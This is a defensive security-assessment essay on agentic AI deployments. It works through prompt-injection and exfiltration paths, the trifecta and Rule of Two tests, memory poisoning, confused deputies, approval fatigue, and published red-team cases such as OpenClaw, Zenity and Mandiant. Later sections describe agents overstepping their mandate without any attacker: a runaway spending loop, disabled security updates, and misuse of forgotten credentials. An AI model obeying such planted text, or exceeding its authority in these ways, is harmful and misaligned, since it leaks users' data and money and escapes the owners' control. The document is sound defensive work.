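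Willison's lethal trifecta is quicker to apply. It consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Willison argues that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into handing over the data. The way out is easy to overlook because loading an image or offering a link to click can be enough.

An agent can send data out through another agent. In *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison describes an attack that PromptArmor demonstrated on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. A web page with an integration guide contained instructions in a one-pixel font. These instructions manipulated the model into collecting credentials and code from the user's workspace and having a second agent leak them by visiting a malicious website. An assessor who counted the ingredients for each agent separately could miss a path like this.

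Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more than data theft. It lists three properties and allows an agent at most two of them in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should act only with human approval or another reliable check. Meta's example is an email bot much like the shop's. Its developers can let it read email only from trusted senders, block its access to private data, or restrict whom it writes to.

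C adds changing state, such as deleting records or placing orders. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the addition because his trifecta covers only data theft. But he objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe, when an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B could change things only where it doesn't matter, such as in an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk". The reply answers the objection, but it depends heavily on what counts as "sensitive". The shop's opening hours are public, yet an agent that could rewrite them could cost the shop a day's trade.

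All three tests take minutes, and all three make mistakes in both directions.

| Test | A false alarm | A missed path |
|---|---|---|
| Taint tracking | The assistant summarises a supplier's newsletter, and the employee then has it send a colleague a lunch invitation | An employee pastes a customer's complaint into an internal document, which the software now treats as written by staff |
| Lethal trifecta | The assistant reads outside mail and can send messages, but only to the shop's own accountant | Planted text makes the assistant delete unpaid invoices, and no data leaves |
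| Rule of Two | An agent browses the web and then permanently loses its outside connections before it opens private files | Planted text enters the agent's memory in one session and takes effect in another |

Most of the false alarms come from counting features without looking at how the shop has limited them. Meta itself accepts the switch in the last row, because the agent never has all three properties at once. The missed paths are more worrying, so the search shouldn't end just because a deployment passes a quick test. If it fails, that is a good reason to draw the full graph.

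### Dormant text, memory and human approvers

Suppose a supplier hid an instruction in a delivery-terms document in January. The document is in a folder that the assistant can search, but nobody has asked about delivery terms since. The technique is still reachable, because the definition requires only that a path exists, and an ordinary question from an employee would lead the assistant to the document. The supplier doesn't need to control when someone asks.

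If the assistant's search doesn't cover the folder, an adversary can't reach the assistant through it. Similarly, CISA counts an unpatched program as outside the execution path if the supplier keeps it only as a way to undo an update. The first claim holds only until somebody adds the folder to the search, and the second until somebody restores the old program. The assessor should name that event in the record.

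Memory is harder, because the path runs through two sessions that can each look harmless.

1. On Monday the assistant reads an email claiming that a supplier has a new address for statements. The send function is off, because the session contains untrusted text. The assistant saves the new address to its memory.
2. On Thursday an employee starts a fresh session and asks the assistant to send out the monthly statements. The session contains no outside mail, so the send function is on.
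3. The software loads the memory, and the statement goes to the adversary.

Whether this breaks the Rule of Two depends on how the assessor classifies memory. Monday's session has all three properties if saving a note counts as changing state, and Thursday's does if the saved note counts as untrustworthy input. Meta describes a new session as one with a fresh context window, but a window isn't really fresh if the software fills it with old notes. The simplest solution is to draw the memory as a data store and list everyone who can write to it, which at the shop includes anyone whose email the assistant reads.

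With agents, the order of an attacker's steps can also matter. Ou and colleagues ignored order by assuming that an attacker never loses anything already gained. In Monday's session, however, getting the text into the context switches off the send function. A graph that treated both conditions as met would show a path that doesn't exist within that session. The assessor should therefore note when each condition holds as well as whether it does.

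Requiring human approval lengthens an adversary's path to the technique but leaves it open, because the employee may approve the wrong thing. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) warns that an approval screen might show "Schedule follow-up emails" while hiding five tool calls, one of them a query of 50,000 customer records. It also warns that some systems might carry out a request automatically if nobody responds in time. Nguyen and colleagues drafted their list of threats with generative AI and had an expert review it, so the list is better as a source of things to check than as evidence of how often they happen.

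The assessor can check most of these in an afternoon. She should check whether the approval screen shows the recipient and the full message, then leave a request unanswered to see what happens. If the request goes through anyway, the shop's system delays messages but doesn't require approval for them.

### Whether a refusal breaks the path

Models often refuse planted instructions. If the shop's assistant refuses 95 out of 100, condition 3 in the graph is neither clearly met nor clearly unmet, and the assessor has to decide whether the path exists.

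An assessor could reasonably treat the path as broken. Every barrier fails sometimes, including locks and passwords, so an assessor who counted every path with any chance of success would report almost everything. Sommestad and Sandström ran into this problem when they added the missing flaws and accepted any level of access as a success. MulVAL then flagged all 40 machines that the teams had taken over, but also the vast majority of those they hadn't.

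One reason to reject this argument is that the stranger can try repeatedly. If a model refuses each attempt with probability *r*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − *r*ⁿ. With a refusal rate of 95%, 14 emails give her about an even chance, and 59 give her a 95% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may refuse the same wording every time. But the stranger can change the wording, and emails cost her almost nothing.

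The refusal rate also depends on who is attacking. Willison summarises *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks got past most of them over 90% of the time. A refusal rate of 95% therefore describes how the model handled a particular set of attacks, and an adversary can try others. Measuring such a rate properly is a task for attack testing.

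The designer of a random six-digit password can work out in advance how often it will fail against any adversary who has to guess, which nobody can currently do for a model's refusals. Each guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, however clever the guesser is, and the system can lock the account after three guesses.

This suggests that an assessor should treat a control as breaking a path only if someone can show that it never fails, or fails at a known and negligible rate, against anything an adversary in that position could try. A send function that rejects every outside address meets this standard, provided that the code works and nobody can change the setting. A control that falls short of it, such as a refusal by the model, lowers the adversary's success rate but leaves the path in place. CISA's requirement that a mitigation completely prevent exploitation leads to the same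 division.

This doesn't make everything reachable. The assessor assumes that the model will sometimes obey and uses the other conditions to separate the serious cases from the harmless ones, as with the contact list on Monday. Vendors seem to do something similar. Willison lists over a dozen AI products with this kind of flaw and reports that vendors usually fixed them by closing the route through which data could leave.

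The refusal rate still belongs in the finding, because it affects how likely the harm is. The assessor might write "reachable by anyone who can email the accounts department; the model refused 95 of 100 planted instructions". If she wrote "not reachable", the head of accounts would have no reason to worry about a stranger who had sent sixty emails.

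## Authority: whose powers the technique would use

A stranger who emails the shop has no account there, so any harm she does through the email assistant depends on powers that belong to somebody else. The assessor records those powers in slot U of the finding. A list of the assistant's permissions would be incomplete, because it leaves out what the assistant can get other systems to do. It also doesn't show which powers are new to the stranger, or whether anyone meant the assistant to have them.

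### Permission, authority and mandate

A permission is an access right that someone has formally granted to a person, account or agent. Authority also includes what a party can get done by influencing others who hold permissions. A mandate is what a responsible person has authorised an agent or user to do.

The distinction between permission and authority comes from Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 computer security paper. In their example, Alice has permission to read a system file and Bob doesn't. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file even though he has no permission. His authority depends on Alice's permission to read the file, her permission to talk to him, and what she chooses to do. An administrator who checked only Bob's permissions would wrongly conclude that Bob couldn't learn what the file says.

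The three concepts come apart in the shop's accounts department too.

| Party | Permission | Authority | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger | None | Obtain invoices through the assistant | None |
| The email assistant | Search the inbox and send mail | The same, plus whatever people and programs do because of its messages | Summarise mail and send the replies that employees ask for |
| An employee | Use the accounts mailbox | The same, plus whatever the assistant does on request | Handle the department's invoices |

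Access-control software checks permissions. When the assistant forwards invoices to the stranger, it uses its permissions to search and send, so the software does not flag the action. The assistant has exceeded its mandate, but the head of accounts may never have written that mandate down. The assessor should ask what the assistant is for and record the answer, because it is hard to show that an agent exceeded an unrecorded mandate.

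Security specialists often recommend "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access it needs. Miller and Shapiro point out that this could mean least permission or least authority, and illustrate the difference with two Unix commands that copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two file names. The program has to open the files itself, so it needs access to every file the user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens the two files and passes them to the program. The program needs no other access, although on ordinary systems it still has more.

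The shop could build its assistant in either style. A send function that accepts any address is like `cp`, because planted text can supply the address. Alternatively, the employee could select an invoice and a recipient, and the software could give the assistant access to only those two. Planted text could then still spoil the covering note but couldn't redirect the invoice. This takes the employee a few clicks, and it wouldn't suit an assistant that has to work out who should receive what.

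### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own permissions in the service of someone who lacks them. The name comes from Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, a short account of an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. He changed some inessential details, but it went roughly like this:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, in a directory called SYSX.
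2. Staff wanted the compiler to save usage statistics in that directory, so they gave it permission to write to the files there.
3. The compiler let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was also in SYSX.
4. The operating system saw that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and allowed the request. The debugging output replaced the company's billing information.

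Hardy blames the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler was supposed to use its own permission for the statistics and the user's permission for the debugging output, but it had no way to tell the operating system which one it was using.

A rule against writing to the billing file would leave the other sensitive files in SYSX unprotected, while a rule against writing to the whole directory would block people with legitimate access to it. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between their two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry the right to use it. A user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without access to the billing file couldn't send output there. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later formally defined the problem in *On access control, capabilities,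 their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* and proved that capability systems differ fundamentally from ordinary access control.

The problem is harder with a language model. Tymshare's programmers knew which lines of the compiler wrote the debugging output, so they could make those lines use the user's authority. A model has no such lines, and if it chose whose authority to use, planted text could influence the choice, so the software around the model has to choose.

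Hardy also notes that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong when staff added the permission. The shop's assessor should therefore reassess the assistant whenever it gains a permission, even if its code and model stay the same.

### Recording what each tool can do

The assessor starts from the list of tools and records five things about each one:

- the identity it runs under, meaning the account or key that other systems see
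- its scopes, meaning what that identity may do and to which data
- who granted them
- which actions need approval
- who may approve those actions.

Suppose the shop has expanded its email assistant and removed the limit on whom it can write to. The record might look like this.

| Tool | Runs as | Scopes | Granted by | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail search | The assistant's account | Read the accounts inbox | Head of accounts | None |
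| Send | The assistant's account | Send mail as accounts | Head of accounts | None |
| Price list | No login | Read current prices | Public page | None |
| Supplier register | The assistant's account | Read suppliers' details; change their bank details | The software supplier's default settings | Any accounts employee, for changes |
| Payment list | The assistant's account | Add entries to Friday's list | Head of accounts | None |
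| Salary report | The payroll account | Read salaries | Payroll manager | None |

The "granted by" column is easy to skip, but here it shows that nobody at the shop decided the assistant should be able to change bank details. The shop could probably remove that permission without anyone noticing, which would be better than keeping it and requiring approval.

Scopes can also be out of date. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a scenario in which a customer support agent keeps relying on permission checks made at start-up. An attacker takes over one of the agent's components and uses the old approvals to reach account-management functions that should need a fresh check for every request. The assessor should therefore note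 when the software checks each scope.

### Calculating borrowed authority

An adversary's borrowed authority is the union of the permissions of every tool that untrusted content can influence, less whatever a working approval blocks:

> B = (P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ) − K

P₁ to Pₙ are the sets of permissions belonging to those tools, and K is the set of actions that the approval blocks. Some of B may be worthless to the adversary because she could do it anyway. If D is everything she could already do, she gains

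> G = B − D

An approval counts as working only if the software can't act without it and the approver checks the request against something the adversary can't alter. To check a change to a supplier's bank details, for example, the employee might phone the supplier on a number from an old contract.

For the stranger who emails the shop, the calculation goes as follows.

1. The salary report runs in a separate session that never loads outside text or the assistant's memory, so the assessor leaves it out.
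2. The permissions of the other five tools combine to {read inbox, send as accounts, read prices, read supplier details, change bank details, add to payment list}.
3. Employees phone suppliers about every change of bank details, so K = {change bank details}. Removing it gives B = {read inbox, send as accounts, read prices, read supplier details, add to payment list}.
4. Anyone can see the prices on the shop's website, so D contains "read prices". This leaves G = {read inbox, send as accounts, read supplier details, add to payment list}.

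Slot U should contain the members of G that the technique uses. For the theft of invoices, these are "read inbox" and "send as accounts". The theft needs both. Without the send function, the assistant could find the invoices but would only show them to the employee. The assessor should therefore look for harmful combinations of members in G, as well as members that are harmful alone.

The calculation gives an upper limit, since it assumes that the model will do whatever the stranger asks with these tools. Miller and Shapiro explain that one can calculate an upper limit on a party's authority from the arrangement of permissions alone, by treating every program as hostile. The result is either a reliable "no" or a "maybe", and taking account of how some programs behave can turn a few of the maybes into noes. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016), which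 Miller co-wrote, proposed formal definitions of such bounds. Subtracting K relies on known behaviour, but the model doesn't refuse planted instructions dependably enough for us to subtract those refusals too.

### Systems that act on the agent's output

The shop's payment program pays every entry on the payment list each Friday, using the bank details in the supplier register. It doesn't check the entries against orders. The assistant has no permission to pay anyone, but it can add entries to the list, so both the assistant and the stranger who manipulates it have some authority over the shop's money.

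To include such a system, the assessor adds to B the actions it would take in response to the agent's output. She then does the same for any system that acts on that system's output, and continues until she finds nothing new. The payment program's bank login would let it pay any account in the country, but its code pays only registered suppliers, so she adds "pay a registered supplier". If she doesn't know how the program behaves, she should add everything its login permits until somebody finds out.

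What this means for the shop depends on the adversary's position and on the approval.

| Adversary | When bank details change | What the adversary can do with Friday's payments |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | The employee phones the supplier | Make the shop pay real suppliers early or twice |
| Stranger | The employee approves every request | Put her own account number in a supplier's record and receive the money |
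| Dishonest supplier | The employee phones the supplier | Get paid for goods that nobody ordered |

The dishonest supplier doesn't need to change any bank details, because the register already contains the right ones. An assessor who considered only strangers might conclude that the phone call solved the problem.

The Australian Signals Directorate describes a larger version, in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the trusted agent's identity. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments*, an article about a report by the network company Cisco, describes a compromised research agent that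 hides instructions in its output, which lead a financial agent to make trades nobody intended. These examples illustrate the mechanism, but they don't show how often it occurs.

People can also act on the assistant's output. If the assistant's summary lists a new bank account for a supplier, an employee might update the register by hand. The assistant then needs no permission to change the register, and no approval request appears. The assessor should ask which decisions people routinely make from the assistant's summaries without opening the original messages.

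### A test on a code assistant

The security company Mandiant described a test of this kind in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, Mandiant's testers targeted a company's internal AI assistant, which managed code repositories and the automated systems that build and release software. The testers used a false pretext to get it to copy sensitive internal repositories to an account they controlled on GitHub, a code-hosting website. The company had approved GitHub as a destination, so nothing blocked the transfer.

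The assistant had a legitimate reason to read the repositories and connect to GitHub, but the testers supplied the access token that let it write to their outside account. An assessor who listed only the permissions the company had granted would have found no permission to write to that account, and might have concluded that the code couldn't leave the company. The assessment therefore has to include any permissions an adversary can supply. An adversary can always grant access to her own account, so the assessor should assume that any site where the public can open accounts will accept stolen data.

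The company's list of approved sites failed for the same reason. It approved the whole website, where both the company and the testers could have accounts. A control that allowed only the company's own GitHub account would have removed "write to an outsider's repository" from B.

The test is good evidence that legitimate permissions can serve an outsider's purpose. It is weaker evidence about who could do this, since Help Net Security doesn't mention what access the testers started with. If an internal assistant takes requests only from staff, the result would apply to a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen employee login, but a stranger would still need to get access first.

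Mandiant's earlier report, *AI risk and resilience* (March 2026), describes a case in which testers used another user's powers. A flaw in an application's access checks let them change a user ID and save a malicious prompt in that user's profile. Whenever the user logged in, the agent emailed private data to the testers. The testers started with permission to use the application, but the data came from the victim's session. For an agent like this, the assessor should run the calculation for the most powerful user whose profile the adversary could alter.

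### What the identity guidance asks for

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend giving every agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, and keeping a registry of the agents that may operate. They also recommend using short-lived credentials for powerful actions, checking permissions afresh for each request, and barring agents from changing their own privileges. They want designers or operators to decide which actions need human approval. If the agent decided, text that can influence it could also influence whether anyone reviews its work.

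All this would make the assessor's record much easier to complete. The agencies are also more cautious than most companies that sell agents, since they advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, the shop shouldn't have connected its assistant to the payment list at all.

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, mostly ask questions. This is a draft concept paper from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of NIST, and it invited comments on a possible project. Several of its questions concern gaps in the calculation above:

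- How can anyone define least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment?
- How can an agent prove that it has the authority to perform a particular action?
- If an agent combines data from several sources, how sensitive is the result, and may the user see it?
- How can a record tie an agent's action back to the human who authorised it?

The last question is whether the assistant had a mandate to act. Giving the email assistant a unique identity would show that it sent the invoices, but not that an employee wanted it to. If each tool call also carried a record of the employee's request, the send function could reject an action that didn't match the request. Someone would still have to decide whether a request to "deal with this morning's mail" covers forwarding an invoice.

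*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports over 600 formal responses to the paper. The centre has published a summary of them but is still collecting comments, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. That source now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI". An assessor can't yet cite the project as a standard that a deployment meets or fails. The paper's initial scope covers agents inside an organisation but not external agents from untrusted sources.

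### When the user already has the access

Suppose the head of accounts, who can read every invoice and email anyone, tells the assistant to send the invoices to a private address. D already contains every permission the technique needs, so G is empty and the assistant isn't a confused deputy. The head of accounts could do the same from an ordinary mail program, and the shop should treat it as insider fraud.

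The result can differ between users of the same agent. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to delete the logs, so it does. G = {delete firewall logs} if the insider works outside the privileged IT group, but G is empty if the insider is an administrator who can already delete those logs.

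A common mistake is to subtract the user's permissions when someone else planted the instruction. Restricting an assistant to what its user can do, a defense companies often cite, is a good limit on what a dishonest user gains, but it doesn't protect the user from a stranger. When a stranger plants the instruction, D contains only what the stranger could already do, which is almost nothing, and G may include everything the user can do.

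An empty G also doesn't always mean that nothing has changed. Mandiant found that language models expose old mistakes in file permissions by making internal data easy to search. An employee may have had access to the directors' pay for years because of a badly configured folder, without knowing that the file existed. The employee has permission to read the file but no mandate to do so, and the assistant makes it easy to find. The assessor should report the folder's permissions, since fixing only the assistant would still leave the employee able to open the file.

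If the assistant acts under its own name and keeps no record of who asked, the user also gains the ability to act anonymously. The assessor should add that ability to G.

### When the approver approves everything

An employee who clicks "approve" without reading blocks nothing, so K is empty. For the stranger, "change bank details" goes back into B. Combined with the payment program, this action lets her steal money, whereas before she could only cause a bookkeeping nuisance.

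NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post about agent identity by two of the concept paper's authors, calls this problem consent fatigue. The post compares it to a login attack in which the attacker keeps sending sign-in requests until the victim accepts one. If an agent keeps asking for permission, people can get used to approving automatically, even when nobody is attacking.

Four hundred approvals with no refusals might mean that the approver is careless or that all 400 requests were fine. If most of the approvals took two seconds, though, nobody phoned a supplier about those requests. With the shop's consent, the assessor can also submit a request that should be refused and see whether the approver refuses it. Until she has such evidence, she should calculate B with and without the approval and report both results, so the head of accounts can see how much depends on one employee's attention.

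The best remedy is usually to ask for approval less often. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends human approval for actions where an error would do serious harm, such as deleting critical records. NIST also mentions approved "flight plans", which are sets of actions a person agrees to in advance. For the shop, this would work only if the employee approves the plan before the assistant reads any outside mail and the software then blocks any action outside it.

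Approval requests can even increase an adversary's power. NIST warns that agents can use the same kind of prompt to ask users for passwords or other sensitive information. If planted text makes the assistant ask for a bank password and the employee types it in, the adversary gains a permission missing from the assessor's record.

### When several programs share an account

A service account is an account that software uses to log in. Suppose the shop's website, stock program and email assistant all share one, and the website needs it to refund orders. The email assistant then also has permission to issue refunds, although nobody gave it a refund tool.

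Whether this matters depends on how the assistant works. If the software lets it call only a fixed set of mail functions, planted text can't make it use them to issue a refund. If it can run code or find the account's key, B should include everything the account can do. NIST points out that people often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that a static key doesn't prove who is using it. An assessor who isn't sure which case applies should include the account's full permissions in B.

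A shared account can also turn ordinary employees into adversaries. If the account can read every mailbox in the company, a junior employee might ask the assistant about the director's mail and get an answer. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a similar example, a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The usual solution is delegated access, in which the assistant acts on behalf of a named user and can reach only that user's data. NIST mentions draft standards that would also narrow the access each time one agent passes work to another.

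Sharing also makes an incident harder to investigate. All three programs appear in the logs under one account name, so the shop may not be able to tell which of them sent a message. It also can't disable the assistant's access without taking the website down.

### When an agent exceeds its mandate without an adversary

An agent can do serious damage without anyone attacking it. In a Mandiant case study, also reported by Help Net Security, an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls to other software in under an hour. This cost about $50,000 and disrupted business transactions. The trouble came from the number of calls, and it is hard to imagine that anyone had authorised spending on that scale.

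No one borrowed the agent's authority, so the calculation of G doesn't apply and slot A of the finding is empty. The Australian Signals Directorate gives another example, in which an agent whose goal is to keep systems running disables security updates to avoid restarts. Agents can also exceed their intended permissions. NIST warns that an agent trying to finish its task may exploit a vulnerability or use forgotten credentials it finds. A permission review can miss this risk because the agent's own account may look properly restricted.

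ATLAS and similar taxonomies describe such cases poorly. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from a NIST workshop, proposes two categories of AI incident. The first is attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection and data poisoning. The second is harm from misuse or malfunction, including agents that meet a goal as literally stated but in unwanted ways. ATLAS fits the first category well, but in the second it can help only with deliberate misuse.

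An assessor could get around this by treating the agent itself as the adversary. That has some merit, since Miller and Shapiro's loosest bound already assumes that every program is hostile, and it shows the most damage an agent could do with its permissions. An assessor could also use ATLAS's entry on data destruction to find records that an agent might delete by accident. But ticking that entry would suggest to readers that somebody might attack, and they might spend money on filtering out malicious text, which wouldn't have stopped the accounting agent. OWASP's rogue agents category is a better starting point.

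The assessor should also change the sentence that the finding completes:

> While doing task J, the agent can use authority U beyond its mandate M and cause harm H, and evidence E supports this.

For the accounting agent, J might be "reconciling the day's transactions", U "make paid calls without limit", and M "spend up to $200 a day". The head of accounts can dispute the $200 figure or have someone set a spending cap without anyone having to imagine an attacker first.

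## Published evidence: what happened in other systems

An assessor filling slot E usually starts with published reports of attacks on other systems, because she can read them before she has access to the deployment. These reports can show that an attack has worked on another system, but whether it would work on the shop's email assistant depends on how much the two systems have in common.

### The maturity grades

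MITRE defines three grades of maturity for ATLAS techniques. The examples below come from the July 2026 data file.

| Grade | Evidence required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique has worked in a research or academic setting | Journals and Conference Proceedings: learning from published papers how a company's AI works |
| Demonstrated | It has worked in a red team exercise or on a realistic AI system | Pre-Print Repositories: doing the same with papers that haven't been peer reviewed |
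| Realized | A threat actor has used it in a real incident | Acquire Public AI Artifacts: collecting public models, datasets or software like the victim's |

A grade has little to do with difficulty. Reading a journal article is about as easy as reading a preprint, and their grades presumably differ only because someone has recorded an attack that used preprints. Searching a company's technical blogs is also graded Feasible. If one of the shop's developers had listed the assistant's tools in a blog post, a stranger could find them in a minute.

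A technique that ATLAS grades Realized can be harmless by itself. Developers download public models every day, and an adversary who downloads one has not yet harmed anyone, although the model may be useful for practising an attack. A tool that returns manipulative text could make the shop's assistant send out invoices, but ATLAS grades that technique only Feasible, so an assessor who sorted techniques by grade would look at the downloads first.

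Cunningham and Dotter describe a new filter on the ATLAS website that lets users sort techniques by maturity when setting priorities. This is a reasonable use of the grades. MITRE (2026) goes further in a report on the AI assistant OpenClaw and treats maturity as "a proxy for real-world likelihood". That is hard to justify, because a single incident anywhere is enough for a grade of Realized, however often attackers have used the technique. The definitions also don't lower a grade when a supplier fixes the flaw.

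### Incidents and exercises

In the July file, MITRE labels 18 of the 64 case studies numbered AML.CS0000 to AML.CS0063 as incidents and the other 46 as exercises. An incident is better evidence than an exercise that somebody wants to carry out an attack, but the label doesn't mean the attack succeeded or that a criminal was involved.

- In July 2025 somebody slipped instructions to delete users' files into an extension for Amazon's programming assistant. Amazon distributed the extension, but a syntax error stopped the code from running.
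- Someone wrote malware containing a prompt injection aimed at AI malware detectors. It didn't work on any of the models that Check Point's researchers tried.
- Researchers got into a private code repository at Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. ATLAS calls this an incident even though the people involved were researchers.

Exercises vary just as much. Zenity's researchers stole customer data from a customer service agent they had built, modelled on one at the consultancy McKinsey. Aim Labs attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot, a product that companies use. Microsoft gave the flaw a public identifier and fixed it, which is good evidence that the attack worked as described.

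To judge an exercise, the assessor should find out who configured the target and which safeguards were on. In one demonstration against the code editor Cursor, the software asked the user before running the malicious command, so the attack also depended on the user carelessly approving it.

The reliability of an incident report depends on who reported it and what they could see. ATLAS includes the case of a man who wore wigs to fool an identity check and collected at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits. The entry cites the prosecutors, and a court sentenced him to prison, so there is little reason to doubt it. In another entry, Anthropic accuses three competing AI labs of using about 24,000 accounts to copy its model's abilities. Anthropic could see the accounts, but it has a commercial interest in the matter, and its own report is the entry's only reference. An assessor relying on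 this case should look for confirmation elsewhere.

### MITRE's OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw, originally called ClawdBot, is a personal assistant that people run on their own computers and talk to through chat apps. It can run commands, and users can extend it with add-ons called skills. In February 2026, MITRE published a rapid investigation of four attacks on OpenClaw that security researchers had reported between January 25 and February 3.

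1. **Exposed control panels.** Jamieson O'Reilly searched the internet and found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels. Some had no login, and a configuration mistake let him bypass the login on others. He found passwords and keys for other services in the settings. He also got the assistant to run commands, in at least one case with full control of its container, the closed-off environment it ran in.
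2. **A poisoned skill.** O'Reilly uploaded a skill with a hidden prompt injection to ClawdHub, a public registry. When users ran it, their assistants executed a command that contacted his server. He used this only to warn them.
3. **One-click takeover.** The company DepthFirst showed that a malicious link could steal the user's access token through the browser. The attacker's code then used the token to switch off user confirmation, leave the container and run commands on the computer itself.
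4. **Remote control through a web page.** HiddenLayer, another security company, hid instructions in a web page that imitated the markers OpenClaw uses to structure its prompts. The model ran a script, which planted further instructions in its future prompts. The attacker could then send new commands from a server.

MITRE's analysts matched the steps of these attacks to ATLAS techniques and joined them into one graph of attack paths. The fourth attack, for example, runs from the web page through prompt injection and a tool call to persistent instructions and remote commands. MITRE has a tool for this kind of work, Attack Flow, which turns evidence from incidents into connected flows, according to MITRE's *Blog Posts*. The shop's attack graph lists conditions that somebody has to check, whereas a graph like MITRE's shows what attackers did on systems where the conditions were already met.

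Three kinds of technique kept recurring: prompt injection (direct and indirect), invoking the agent's tools, and changing the agent's configuration. In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) calls such techniques chokepoints. Blocking a step that many attack paths share stops several attacks at once, but MITRE listed its mitigations for changes to the agent's configuration as "still under investigation".

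The recurrence is much weaker evidence about what attackers will do. It comes from only four cases, two of them by the same man, and researchers tend to publish attacks that are new or striking. ATLAS labels all four as exercises, but MITRE's report and Sundar's announcement call them incidents, and *OpenClaw attacks* (2026), from the security company Adversa AI, calls them "four confirmed attack cases". An assessor who read only that article could easily think that criminals had carried out the attacks.

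Numbers can also change from one source to another. MITRE's report gives over 4,000 downloads of the poisoned skill within an hour, while the ATLAS case study gives 16 users who downloaded and ran it in the first eight hours. The report links the larger number to flaws in the registry's programming interface that created false trust in the skill. Most of those downloads probably didn't come from people, so 16 is the better figure for an assessor to use.

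Criminals have attacked OpenClaw users in a campaign that isn't among MITRE's four cases, which were exercises. The security company Conscia describes 341 malicious skills in the registry, about 12% of the total. Most of them delivered software that steals data from Macs. For a company whose staff install OpenClaw skills, this campaign matters more than any of the exercises.

### Carrying a case over to another deployment

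A case supports a claim about another deployment only if that deployment shares the features that made the attack work. For the OpenClaw cases, those features are roughly as follows.

| Case | What the other deployment must share |
|---|---|
| Exposed control panels | A control panel that outsiders can reach, a missing or faulty login, and stored credentials; for the takeover, also a tool that runs commands |
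| Poisoned skill | Add-ons from a public registry, whose text the model treats as instructions, and a tool that runs commands without approval |
| One-click takeover | OpenClaw older than version 2026.1.29, in which Conscia reports a fix; a user who opens the link; settings that the stolen token can change |
| Remote control through a web page | Outside pages in the model's input, software that lets page text imitate its markers, a tool that runs commands without approval, and a way for those commands to alter future prompts |

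The shop's email assistant has no skills and can't run commands, but it reads text from strangers. The fourth case therefore supports the claim that such text can steer an agent, but not that a stranger could take over the shop's computers.

Zenity's exercise is a much better match. Its customer service agent read an email inbox, had access to customer records and could send email. The researchers first sent prompts to find out what tools the agent had, then wrote one that made it send out private customer data by email. The shop's assistant has the same inputs and powers, as long as nothing restricts whom it can email.

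Zenity's agent, however, acted whenever mail arrived, while the shop's waits for an employee to ask for a summary. Microsoft, whose software Zenity used to build the agent, also made changes that stopped the original prompts from working, though MITRE warns that others may still work. The shop's assessor could cite the case as a good reason to test the assistant. If a case doesn't match, she can't use it as evidence, but the assistant may still be vulnerable in some other way.

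### A ranking for hospitals

Some studies pool the evidence for a whole industry. In *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats*, Rahi, Siddika and colleagues (2026) ranked 333 ATT&CK techniques by how widely attackers use them and how well defenders can detect them. They started from 25 attacker groups, 14 malware families and 5 campaigns with a documented history of targeting healthcare. They measured detectability by counting the data sources, such as types of log, that ATT&CK lists for detecting each technique.

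| Tier | Rule | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| 1, immediate | At least ten entities use it; or at least six do and ATT&CK lists two or fewer data sources; or it is linked to a flaw that ransomware attackers have exploited | 42 |
| 2, strategic | Three to nine entities use it | 103 |
| 3, contextual | Everything else | 188 |

A hospital's security team can use this ranking to decide what to work on first. Bringing attack tools into a network ranks highest, with 22 entities, followed by PowerShell, a Windows command language, with 19. Free detection rules already exist for 12 of the 42 techniques in Tier 1, so those 12 are a sensible place to start.

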